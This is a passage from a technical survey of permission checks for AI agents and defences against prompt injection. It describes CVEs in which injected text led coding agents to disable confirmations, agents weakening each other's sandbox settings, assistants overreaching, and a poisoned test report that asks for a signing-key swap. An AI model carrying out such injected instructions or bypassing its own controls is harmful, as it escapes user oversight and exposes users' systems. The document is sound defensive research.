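Adding randomness does not help either. A rule that allows the change with probability *q* is wrong with probability *q* in the contractor's case and 1 − *q* in the director's, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

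Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no rule of this kind can block every unauthorised action and also allow every authorised one. They word the formal proposition a little too strongly, stating that no such rule can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. A rule that refuses everything can guarantee that, as they acknowledge later when they describe a defence that prevents all misuse but completes no tasks.

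The proof also requires the two contexts to be identical, and they would differ if the harness added the author's name to each note. The model could then tell the cases apart, but the evidence suggests it might not do so reliably. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage could outweigh its role marker. A contractor can also type the finance director's name into a note. Ordinary code can avoid these problems by looking up the recorded author and that person's permissions, but then the harness makes the decision rather than the planner.

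This works only if the harness has accurate records. If the contractor has stolen the director's password, both the harness and the model will identify the director as the author. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proposed rule, which allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission for it, depends on the same records.

### How an injection becomes a grant

If a planner can approve its own requests for access, it bases each approval on its context, which includes any text an attacker has injected. This is true even if it has been instructed to approve only what the task needs. An injection that causes the planner to propose a harmful action might also cause it to approve permission for that action. The permission check would then add no protection, because the attacker has to manipulate only one system.

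A mail assistant without permission to send email cannot forward messages to an attacker. If its planner can grant that permission, this protection depends on the model's resistance to injection, which developers can measure but not guarantee.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because a stored grant outlasts the injection, so the attacker needs to succeed only once. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker making independent attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 350 tries. Correlation between attempts would probably slow the attacker down, as it did in the tests of Opus 4.5.

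Asking a second model to approve the request may reduce mistakes, but that model has the same problem if it also sees only the text. The planner can still request more access and give reasons. The harness should treat those reasons as unverified claims, since an attacker may have supplied them.

### What better models still contribute

Model-level defences can still be useful. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that these defences provide no guarantee, not that they always fail. Anthropic reports that, in tests of its browser extension, improved safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. An operator whose agents face many crude attacks would notice that difference, and Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

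Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove a second proposition, that permissions alone cannot determine which action a user wants. Two users may have identical mailboxes and assistants that are allowed to both archive messages and reply to them. One user wants a message archived, and the other wants it answered. Because the permission records are the same and allow both actions, a rule that consults only those records cannot choose the right action for each user. The model has to interpret the user's request to make that choice.

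They conclude that a usable agent needs both a check outside the model to determine which actions are possible and a model to choose among them. An injection can still influence that choice. For example, it could induce an assistant that is allowed to reply to customers to send one of them a false answer.

Copty and colleagues try to catch such cases by comparing an agent's behaviour with a written profile of its purpose, permitted tasks and limits. For example, a request to analyse a malicious prompt may be appropriate for a security agent, but a travel-planning agent has no reason to follow that prompt. The researchers tested the method on more than 10,000 runs of AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks. Given one run that violated the agent's purpose and one that did not, their detector scored the violating run as riskier about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for an existing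 monitor. The profile does not grant permissions, so a mistaken judgement can let a bad action through only if the agent already had permission to take it.

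## Putting the permission check out of the agent's reach

The planner cannot be left to decide what an agent may do, so other software has to check each tool call before it takes effect. In operating-system design, the standard for such a check is the reference monitor, an idea from US military research in the early 1970s. A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other object. The system must always invoke it, the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

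A system prompt meets none of them. Surapani and colleagues also give a reason to keep the check outside the model even when there is no attacker. Developers train agents on measurable substitutes for what they want, and agents sometimes learn to satisfy the substitute while defeating its purpose. An agent trained this way is a poor judge of what its user authorised, even if it never reads malicious text.

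### Covering every route to an action

Surapani and colleagues describe a constructed example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The harness permits the assistant only to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The harness allows the calendar call and labels the returned text as untrusted. The planner then proposes to look up the salary in the HR system and email it. Without needing to recognise the invitation as malicious, the harness denies both calls because the task's permissions cover neither and because untrusted text prompted them.

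The same email can lead to a different result if the permission check runs somewhere else. A gateway here is a server that receives calls to a group of tools and forwards the ones it allows.

| Where the check runs | Information it has | Decision on the salary email | How a call could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Can deny it, but has no record of where the arguments came from unless the harness supplies one | A sub-agent calls the mail tool by another path |
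| Harness with provenance records | The task, earlier calls and source labels | Denies it, because the task includes no permission to send | A script or other program contacts the mail service directly |
| Wrapper around the mail tool | Recipient and message | Can deny all outside recipients, but cannot tell this email from one the user wanted | Another tool sends the message |
| Gateway in front of the mail service | A valid token and an outside address | Must deny all outside mail or allow this email | A program connects to the service without using the gateway |
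| Mail service | The credential and the requested operation | Denies it if the credential does not permit sending | None, for mail sent from this account |

A check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the mailbox is harder to avoid. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several checks. The harness can make the detailed decision, and the service can refuse calls that bypass the harness.

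The harness is not enough when the agent can run shell commands. Suppose the harness blocks email to outside addresses. It receives each shell command as a line of text, which might start a mail program or run a script that the agent wrote earlier. A rule that blocks certain command names will miss the script. Teaching slides from UT Austin make the general point that a blocklist cannot block what it does not match.

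An operating-system sandbox handles this better because its limits apply to every process the command starts. It can deny the script network access no matter what the script contains. But if the task requires a connection to the mail service, the sandbox cannot determine which emails the user wanted. A designer can remove the shell, as Cline decided to do for its future automation, or keep it and enforce limits through the operating system.

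Developers can also let tool calls bypass the permission check by accident. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a developer supply a function that decides whether to allow a tool call. The harness runs this function only if no earlier step has approved the call. Anthropic warns that a permission mode or an allow rule can approve a tool first, in which case the function's checks never apply to that tool. A developer who tests the function separately would find that it works, and would need to trace calls through the whole harness to discover the gap.

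### Limiting what a credential can do

The mail service's check is limited by the credential it receives. If the calendar assistant holds a token that permits both reading the calendar and sending email, a script can use that token to send email without going through the harness's check, and the mail service will accept the request.

A scoped credential prevents this because the service accepts it only for stated operations on stated objects. If the calendar assistant held a token that only permitted it to read one calendar, the service would refuse a script that used the token to request an email. Cline's token for nightly releases, by contrast, could also publish production releases.

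Credentials stored on the same machine need the same attention, even if the developer never meant the agent to use them. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes flaws that could have let attackers steal GitHub tokens from a developer's computer. Someone with a stolen token can use it from another machine, where neither the harness nor the sandbox has any effect.

Large cloud platforms provide a service-side check, but it is usually coarse. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where every call passes through Amazon's ordinary access-control system. The agent uses a service role, an identity with its own permissions, and the request does not identify the person the agent is working for. If the role can read every customer's file, the agent can read them all on behalf of an employee who is allowed to read only ten. When one agent calls another,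 it also uses the role's permissions, and the platform does not automatically limit them to what the user delegated.

One remedy is to apply the user's own permissions when the system retrieves data. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend this in guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. If an employee cannot open a record through the normal application, the agent working for that employee should not be able to retrieve it either. The system should filter the results before they reach the model, because the planner can disclose anything already in the context. Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend refusing any tool call unless a rule allows it, and keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

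A developer can give different credentials to different parts of a system. OpenAI tells developers to give their application a key with named permissions for managing agent sessions and running the model. The executor, which connects the developer's own environment to OpenAI's service, gets a separate key that can connect environments but cannot authorise any other operation on OpenAI's interface. If code that the agent runs can read the executor's key, an attacker who steers the agent gains much less than they would from the application's key.

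Like a capability, a scoped credential does not protect an assistant whose task requires it to both read and send mail.

### Settings files that agents could edit

A permission check that covers every call still fails if the agent can change the rules the check applies. Coding agents are especially exposed because their main job is to write files in the project folder, where teams keep settings so that everyone on the project can share them.

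*GitHub Copilot*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the vulnerability CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot, a coding agent that runs in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Copilot could create and edit files in the project folder without asking, and it saved each change to disk immediately. VS Code read some of its settings from a file in that folder, including an experimental setting that turned off all confirmations. A prompt injection could therefore induce Copilot to change that setting and then run shell commands without the developer's approval.

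Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in its August release. While answering Microsoft's questions, Rehberger found that Copilot could also write to other files with similar effects, including the file that defines the editor's automated tasks, the list of tool servers, and the settings of other agents.

A file can also be dangerous without holding any permissions. The Hacker News (2025) describes flaws in Copilot, Cursor and other coding tools that let an injection change which program the editor runs for a routine job, so that the editor would run the attacker's program. Anthropic addressed this in Claude Code with a security warning. The same report lists CVE-2025-64660, a later flaw in Copilot involving workspace files. These files list the folders that the editor opens together, and they can override those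 folders' settings. The attack worked only if the agent was configured to write files without approval.

Cursor versions before 1.3.9 asked for approval before editing a dotfile but not before creating one, according to GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Many settings files are dotfiles, which are files whose names begin with a dot. If a project had no editor settings file, an injection could get the agent to create one and use its settings to run code. This flaw is CVE-2025-54130.

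MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025, CVE-2025-54135) describes the same gap for the file that lists MCP tool servers. An attacker who could add a server to that list could make Cursor run code. SecurityWeek reports that Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, also found that suggested edits to the list took effect before the user accepted them. Version 1.3.9 fixed both catalogued flaws.

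Three more vulnerability records for Cursor appeared on 3 October 2025. GCVE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025) describes CVE-2025-61590 as a bypass of the fix for the earlier settings-file flaw. That fix did not cover workspace files, which hold similar settings and which the editor sometimes creates automatically. Version 1.7 fixed this.

GCVE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) describes a flaw in how Cursor compared file names. Cursor's check was case-sensitive, but some file systems are not, so a name with different capitals could pass the check and still refer to the protected file. Version 1.7 of the editor fixed this. GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) describes the same weakness in the permission file for Cursor's command-line agent. Cursor had written a fix but had not yet released it when the record appeared.

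In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-62453, a flaw that let an attacker bypass VS Code's protections for sensitive files. Microsoft classified the cause as improper validation of a model's output. Microsoft's 2026 advisory *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes a flaw that let malicious content make the agent write outside the folder the user had opened. It affected users who had turned on automatic approval of edits, and Microsoft has released a fix. Protecting only the settings inside the project would not have stopped an agent from changing settings elsewhere.

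In these records, vendors repeatedly protected the reported file or operation, and researchers then reached the same settings through a different file, operation or spelling. The records do not show that anyone used the flaws in a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the Cursor flaws when the records appeared.

### Agents that change each other's settings

After Rehberger's earlier reports, some vendors began to require approval before an agent overwrote its own settings. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes how Rehberger bypassed this requirement by using two agents. Copilot could create or edit Claude Code's settings and its list of tool servers. Claude Code would load the changes when the developer next used it, and could then alter Copilot's settings.

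This can happen without any agent intending it, because an injection in Copilot's context can start the sequence and Claude Code loads the altered file during normal start-up. Willison (2025) observes in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that locking an agent's own settings no longer helps once another agent runs in the same environment. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might improve its protections. He recommends isolating each agent's configuration from the other agents and requiring approval before an agent writes to any dotfile or hidden folder.

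The problem remained in March 2026. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) describes experiments with Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Each agent usually refused to weaken its own settings but would weaken the other's. Codex's sandbox made Codex's configuration folder read-only but treated Claude Code's folder as an ordinary part of the project.

Kaplan gives no success rates, so his results show that the route existed but not how reliably an attacker could use it. He also notes that some refusals came from the models themselves, which a jailbreak might overcome. Blocking writes to the configuration is more durable, provided the block covers every agent that shares the folder.

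### An audit of write access

A developer can look for these flaws without devising an attack. Let *R* be everything the enforcement layer reads when it decides what to allow. Let *W₁*, *W₂* and so on be everything that each agent can change. The requirement is then

*R* ∩ (*W₁* ∪ *W₂* ∪ … ∪ *Wₙ*) = ∅.

If an object belongs to both sets, an attacker who steers one of the agents may be able to change the result of a later check. If no object belongs to both and the lists are complete, no write by an agent can change what the enforcement layer reads. Some overlaps will be harmless, but removing one is usually easier than proving that nobody can exploit it.

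Most of the work is in making the lists complete. *R* should include:

- settings in the project, the user's home folder and any central policy;
- files that do not exist yet but would take effect if someone created them;
- every kind of file that can hold the same setting, such as an editor's workspace files;
- files that determine which programs or tool servers run outside the agent's restrictions;
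- the enforcement program itself and anything that controls how it starts.

For each item, the developer should check the file that the system will open. Two names may refer to the same file if they differ only in capitalisation or if one is a symbolic link, a file that points to another. Comparing the names as text would miss both cases.

*W* has to include every operation, not only editing. Creating a file can introduce a permissive setting, deleting one can remove a prohibition, and renaming a folder can replace its entire contents. *W* must also include indirect changes, so if an agent can edit a script that another program runs with wider access, everything that program can change belongs in the agent's *W*. The operating system's records do not show these changes, so someone has to trace them.

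Suppose a developer uses two coding agents on one project. One is sandboxed and can write anywhere in the project except its own settings folder and the folder where Git keeps its records. The other runs unsandboxed under the developer's account and asks before it edits its own settings. This setup resembles the one Kaplan tested. The audit still counts writes that require approval, because their safety depends on the person who approves them.

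| What the enforcement layer reads, or what can replace it | Sandboxed agent can write it? | Unsandboxed agent can write it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed agent's project settings | No | Yes | Make them read-only for both agents |
| Unsandboxed agent's project settings | Yes | Yes, with approval | Make them read-only for both agents |
| Both agents' settings in the home folder | No | Yes | Put the unsandboxed agent in a sandbox |
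| Lists of tool servers in the project | Yes | Yes | Make them read-only for both agents |
| Editor settings, task files and workspace files | Yes | Yes | Make them read-only and block creation of new ones |
| Scripts that Git runs automatically | No | Yes | Make Git's folder read-only for both agents |
| Shell start-up files and the agents' program files | No | Yes | Put the unsandboxed agent in a sandbox |
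| Central policy file owned by an administrator | No | No, if the developer's account lacks administrator rights | Keep those rights away from both agents |

Seven of the eight rows fail at first. Auditing only the sandboxed agent would have found three of these failures, and checking only each agent's own settings would have found fewer than three.

After the repairs, neither agent can directly write anything in the first column, but an indirect route may remain. An agent can edit the project's test code, which the developer may then run outside the sandbox. The tests run with the developer's access, so they can change settings in the home folder. The developer can close this route by running project code in a sandbox, or by keeping the decisive rules in a policy file that the developer's own account cannot change.

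The repairs also make some work less convenient. An agent cannot commit code while Git's folder is read-only, because a commit writes to that folder. It cannot add a tool server or correct a faulty editor setting by itself either. The developer can make these changes outside the agent's session, or use a separate program that checks its arguments and makes one of the changes.

Anthropic confirms that instruction files such as CLAUDE.md do not change what Claude Code allows, so they belong in the inventory of untrusted content and not in *R*.

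### How current coding agents protect their settings

Claude Code now blocks the direct equivalent of the original Copilot flaw. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a project's settings files cannot start a session in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, or turn on auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode also has no effect, so an injection cannot switch modes just by persuading the model.

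Claude Code also protects certain folders from automatically approved writes. Anthropic lists the folders used by Git, Claude Code, two families of code editors and a tool that manages Git's automatic scripts. Bypass mode removes the approval prompts for these folders, but rules that explicitly deny an action still apply. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

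An audit also needs to cover project files and the settings in the user's home folder. A project file can still select the mode that approves file edits and common file commands without asking. Home folder settings can start a terminal session with permissions bypassed, so another agent that can write to that folder could weaken Claude Code's permission checks without using any of Claude Code's tools.

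Codex relies more on its sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, reports that Codex keeps Git's folder and its own settings folder read-only inside a writable project, even if the user's policy allows writes to them. On Linux, its default sandbox also blocks protected paths that do not exist yet. This prevents the kind of gap Cursor had, where the agent needed approval to edit a settings file but not to create one.

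Those automatic protections do not cover every other agent's files, but a developer can add rules to protect the rest. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that allows writes throughout a project except in a folder of development-environment settings, which stays read-only. The developer in the worked audit could use similar rules for the other agent's settings and the editor's files.

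Both products also support central policies that settings in a project or home folder cannot override. Kaplan recommends these for the two-agent problem, although an administrator has to install them and configure each agent separately. OpenAI uses this approach for its own staff. Its requirements file permits only the read-only and project-writing sandbox modes, so a change to an ordinary Codex settings file cannot remove the sandbox. An audit should confirm that an administrator owns the policy file, because the policy offers no protection if an agent can replace the file.

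### Keeping the check small enough to verify

The last requirement of a reference monitor, that it can be verified, is the hardest for a coding agent to meet. Reviewers cannot verify a permission check unless they know all the files that influence it, and a modern editor has many settings files, extensions and ways to start a program, any of which may affect what the agent can do. The developers who repaired Cursor's first settings flaw missed the workspace files, which belonged to a different feature of the editor.

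A designer can reduce the problem by moving the decision into a small program with its own account and policy file. The harness sends it the requested operation, the object and the identity of the principal. The program compares them with recorded rules and refuses anything the rules do not cover. Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest the policy engines Cedar and Open Policy Agent for this purpose. Surapani and colleagues discuss Progent, a research system that also checks each tool's name and arguments against explicit rules.

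Before making the comparison, the program has to convert each argument to a standard form. For a file, this means following links and applying the file system's rules for names. An email tool should distinguish saving a draft from sending a message, because a rule that treats them as one operation will either block harmless drafts or allow unwanted mail. The program also relies on accurate tool descriptions. If a tool called "read report" also updates the report, a program that correctly allows reading based on the tool's name will allow the update too.

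A shell command is difficult to check before it runs because a short line of text can start a long and unpredictable series of operations. A sandbox does not need to interpret the command, because the operating system checks each file or network connection when a process tries to open it, even if the request comes from a script that the harness has never inspected. Reviewers still have to trust the operating system, which is large, but they do not have to predict what every command will do.

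A classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode cannot meet this requirement, because nobody can examine all its possible decisions. Explicit rules can also contain mistakes, such as the error in how Cursor compared capital letters, but there a reviewer could find the exact comparison that failed, correct it, and test every protected name again.

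## Setting permissions before the agent reads untrusted content

Even a well-protected permission check will enforce bad rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a rule-based check for tool calls and warns that a deterministic check still gives wrong answers if a rule is wrong or an exception is missing. The designer therefore has to decide what the rules should allow and who may set them.

One fixed set of rules for every task is usually too broad. A mail assistant needs to send mail when its user asks it to reply to a colleague, but not when the user asks for a summary. If the rules always permit sending, a malicious email can exploit that permission during the summary. The harness can instead choose permissions for each task, but it has to base them only on trusted input and fix them before the agent reads anything else, or an attacker's email could influence the choice.

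Bouras and colleagues treat three of a coding agent's inputs as trusted: the user's request, the developer's system prompt, and the user's private settings. Everything from the repository or from a command's output is untrusted, including project instruction files. Their system, CapScope, applies this rule to an agent that delegates parts of its work to sub-agents. CapScope runs on Pi, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents.

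### Permissions that the harness can compare

CapScope records each permission as a capability, Cap[*e*, *φ*]. The effect type *e* is Read, Write or Exec (running a command). The scope test *φ* takes the arguments of a tool call and returns true or false. A capability covers a tool call if the call has effect *e* and its arguments pass *φ*.

For a file, the scope test resolves symbolic links and references to parent folders, then checks that the path lies within a stated folder. For a command, the harness splits the line into separate commands and rejects the whole line if one command's output would become part of another command. Each command must either be a basic reading or navigation command or begin with an allowed program and arguments. Permission to run pytest, which runs Python tests, therefore does not extend to a second command on the same line.

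CapScope's model names files as text and never holds a capability, unlike the compiler in Hardy's solution. The harness looks for a matching entry in the table it keeps for that agent. The model can still name the wrong file, and the harness will allow the call if that file is within the agent's scope.

### Mint, Derive and Invoke

CapScope has three rules. Below, *D* is the task's ceiling, which contains every capability that any agent may receive during the task, and *S* is the store of capabilities that one agent holds.

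Mint creates authority from the trusted input *I*, which consists of the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. In a separate call made before the agent starts work, a model predicts from *I* which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and compiles it into a policy *P*, which produces a set of capabilities *C*:

*P*(*I*) = *C*, and *D* becomes *D* ∪ *C*.

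The ceiling starts empty for each task, so no capabilities carry over from earlier work. The harness then freezes it. Adding a capability later requires another Mint, which the user must approve outside the conversation.

Derive applies when an agent delegates work. The agent's model proposes a set of capabilities *C′* for the sub-agent, and the harness keeps only those that the ceiling contains:

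*S* = {*c′* ∈ *C′* : *c′* ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}.

Here *c′* ⪯ *c* means that both capabilities have the same effect type and that any arguments that pass the test in *c′* also pass the test in *c*. Permission to write anywhere in the source folder can shrink to permission to write one file, but the reverse is impossible. The harness can make this comparison because it stores scopes as folder names and lists of commands, not as arbitrary code. If a sub-agent delegates further, its own store replaces *D*.

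Invoke applies to every tool call. A tool *t* runs with arguments *a* only if

some Cap[*e*, *φ*] ∈ *S* has eff(*t*) = *e* and *φ*(*a*) = true,

where eff(*t*) is the tool's effect type. Otherwise the harness refuses the call and tells the model why.

Together, these rules limit what an injection can do. Only Invoke runs a tool call, and it requires a capability already in the agent's store. Derive never adds a capability outside the ceiling to a sub-agent's store, and only Mint can raise the ceiling. Every call that runs therefore traces back to a Mint based on trusted input. This holds if every call goes through the harness and the harness's scope tests are correct.

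The top-level agent, or orchestrator, is a special case because it can have fewer permissions than it is allowed to grant to sub-agents. For example, it might only be able to read files itself but still be able to give a sub-agent permission to write them. An injection in the orchestrator's context then cannot make it edit a file directly, but could make it create a sub-agent that does.

### A poisoned test report

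Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests in a login module. Mint produces permission to read the project, write in the source folder, and run pytest and a type checker. The orchestrator gives the test run to a sub-agent called the runner and the code change to another called the patcher. The runner receives permission only to read the tests folder and run pytest.

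An attacker has altered a test fixture, a file that prepares data for the tests. When the runner executes the tests, their output includes an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and must be replaced in the source code. The attacker chose the new key and could use it to forge login tokens. The runner's model treats the notice as genuine and proposes the edit.

| Policy | What it permits | Decision on the edit |
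|---|---|---|
| Static, the same for every task | Everything except familiar hazards, such as reading credential files or running destructive commands | Allows it, because the key is in an ordinary source file |
| Task-wide, shared by all agents | Whatever this repair needs | Allows it, because the repair needs to write in the source folder |
| Per-agent | Whatever each agent's part of the repair needs | Refuses it, because the runner has no Write capability |

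The task-wide policy cannot block this edit without also blocking the repair, because the patcher and the runner share the same permissions.

The runner can still report the notice to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator acts on it and instructs the patcher to replace the key, a patcher with write access to the whole source folder can do so. Limiting the patcher's write access to the file that contains the bug would prevent this, unless the bug is in the key file.

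### Results from 300 runs

The researchers tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. They placed the same malicious instruction in one of five channels: the README, an instruction file called AGENTS.md that the harness loads automatically, a skill file (a reusable prompt template stored in the project), a source comment, or the test output. The instruction was to run a project utility or write to a project file. Either action could be legitimate in other maintenance work, but neither was needed to fix the bug. Each successful attack left a marker on disk, so the researchers could score it without relying on the agent's report.

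All four conditions used the same small model, Qwen3.5-Flash, with an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests. Three trials of each combination gave 300 runs, or 75 per condition.

| Condition | Attack took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Static policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Task-wide policy | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
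| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The static policy made almost no difference because it did not prohibit the actions the attacker wanted. Removing permissions the task did not need prevented some attacks, and dividing the remaining permissions among the agents prevented most of the other attacks. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness allowed it in only three. Most of the protection therefore came from the permission check rather than the model's behaviour.

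CapScope roughly doubled the mean time. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean above the median of 208 seconds. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the injected action, it tried more than once, and each refusal led to more work. A person watching the agent could stop it after the first refusal, but the researchers did not test this.

The experiment is small and does not cover large code changes or long projects, where predicting the necessary permissions would be harder. It also used the same instructions in every condition, so it does not test CapScope against an attacker who adapts to it.

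### The attacks that worked and the repairs that failed

Attacks on CapScope succeeded only through AGENTS.md, in 3 of the 15 runs that used this channel, compared with 11 of 15 under the task-wide policy. The orchestrator, which normally reads this file, also writes the subtasks and requests permissions for the sub-agents.

Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still work. A sub-agent may receive more permission than it needs, such as write access to a whole folder when it only has to change one file. Injected text may also influence the subtask, so that the orchestrator requests the permission the attacker wants, or the harness adds it when filling in what the subtask seems to need. Derive accepts the permission in both cases because it is within the ceiling.

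A stricter harness could also set each sub-agent's permissions before the orchestrator reads the project. This would prevent the orchestrator from granting permissions under an attacker's influence, but the harness would have to predict how to divide the work before any agent had looked at the code.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the ceiling omitted permission to write source code, so the patcher could not make the repair. In another two, the runner proposed the correct edit but had no permission to make it, and the workflow never passed the job to the patcher. The remaining three runs ended with all tests passing but reached the time limit, so the researchers counted them as failures.

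Only the first two failures came directly from a ceiling that was too restrictive. Counting the three late repairs as successes would bring the total to 71 of 75, close to the 72 under ambient authority. However, the permission system's repeated refusals may have contributed to those delays.

### Whether the model grants itself permission

The same language model can plan the agent's actions and propose CapScope's ceiling, because it proposes the ceiling before it sees any of the attacker's text. The first model call receives no file contents or tool output, and the harness freezes the ceiling before the agent reads any. This avoids the danger of letting a planner approve its own requests, which is that an injection could prompt both the request and the approval.

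This also avoids the problem that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt identified, in which a model receives identical text from two people with different permissions. At this stage the user should be the only author, and the policy is meant to reflect the user's wishes.

Some of the trusted input can come from other people. CapScope's first call reads file names, and anyone who contributes a file chooses its name. A name could contain an instruction to the model or make an unrelated folder look necessary for the task. Bouras and colleagues excluded such attacks from their evaluation, so their result depends on the file names being harmless.

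Conseca, a system for computer-using agents that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe in *Contextual Agent Security*, has the same weakness. Their prototype treats file names, folder names and email addresses as trusted when it writes a policy. They note that an email address could in principle contain malicious instructions, and they leave the developer to decide which information to trust.

Pasted text in the user's request is a similar risk, because its author could influence the ceiling for the entire task.

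A harness can reduce these risks by giving the first call only the words the user typed and the file names from a version of the project that a maintainer has reviewed. The code that validates the proposal can also enforce fixed limits, such as never granting write access to settings files. Those limits hold even if nobody notices a malicious file name.

### Policies written by people

An expert can write rules that reflect knowledge a model lacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested both model-written and handwritten rules on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The model's rules reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the handwritten rules reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that got past the model's rules used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. The researchers think a person would also struggle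 to tell these tools apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust.

Ordinary users may not write such decisive rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Thirty-five of them each wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act.

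Everyone then supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sometimes went beyond what the user had requested. The people who had written rules blocked about 40% of these actions, compared with about 60% among people who approved or refused each action. The assistant overreached without an injection, so the study does not measure resistance to attackers. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Even so, the rules were mostly undecided, which is a warning to designers who expect users to set firm limits in advance.

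### Policies written from the request alone

Like CapScope, Conseca has a model write the policy before the agent starts work, and ordinary code then enforces it. For each operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable, and why. The written reasons let an expert review the policy.

In one example from Tsai and Bagdasarian, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to her company's domain if the subject includes the word "urgent", and it forbids deleting mail. The policy looks reasonable, but it has two errors that are easy to miss. The stated reason limits recipients to people on a list of work users, while the rule accepts any address at that domain. The rule for the sender accepts any name that contains "alice".

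Tsai and Bagdasarian compared four arrangements on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes, because every task required some change.

They also planted an email that asked for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. That request let the emails' senders influence what the agent did, and the policy could not distinguish the senders the user meant from the attacker. The test used a single injection, so it illustrates the method but doesn't establish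 how often it works.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measures how often models make mistakes when translating written access requirements into formal rules in one attempt. In 62.5% of the policies meant to deny an action, the model wrote the denial incorrectly. It also omitted the ownership condition from 60% of policies that needed one, and the status condition from 44%. Such an omission could make a rule for the nurse assigned to a patient apply to every nurse.

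A policy with these errors still compiles, so software that checks only syntax will accept it. The figures come from a baseline that the researchers were trying to improve, and better methods may do better. Even so, validation code should probably compare a proposed policy with the stated requirements, not just check that it runs.

### Policies that change as work proceeds

Some requests contain too little information for a complete policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Progent's first policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so a model proposes adding permission to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient.

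Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. When the model proposes a new policy *P′*, Progent checks whether

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true together, checks whether the new policy allows anything that the old one prohibited. If it doesn't, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise, the new policy widens access and requires approval. If a later email tricks the model into proposing a policy that allows sending the inbox to an outsider, the solver detects the wider access.

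The solver cannot determine whether the wider access is legitimate. Alice's list and the attacker's instruction both arrive in emails, and both lead the model to request new permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen restrictions when a tool result contains an injection. That can still happen if a reviewer approves the request, or if the operator has configured Progent to approve every request.

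On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent, 2.5% when Progent kept its initial policy throughout, and 1.0% when it accepted every policy update, including those that widened access. Accepting every update probably did better than accepting none because many updates removed permissions the agent no longer needed. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every request for wider access.

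Only 6% of the updates widened access, which suggests that approvals would be rare. However, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. An agent that had to change its plan more often would probably need more approvals.

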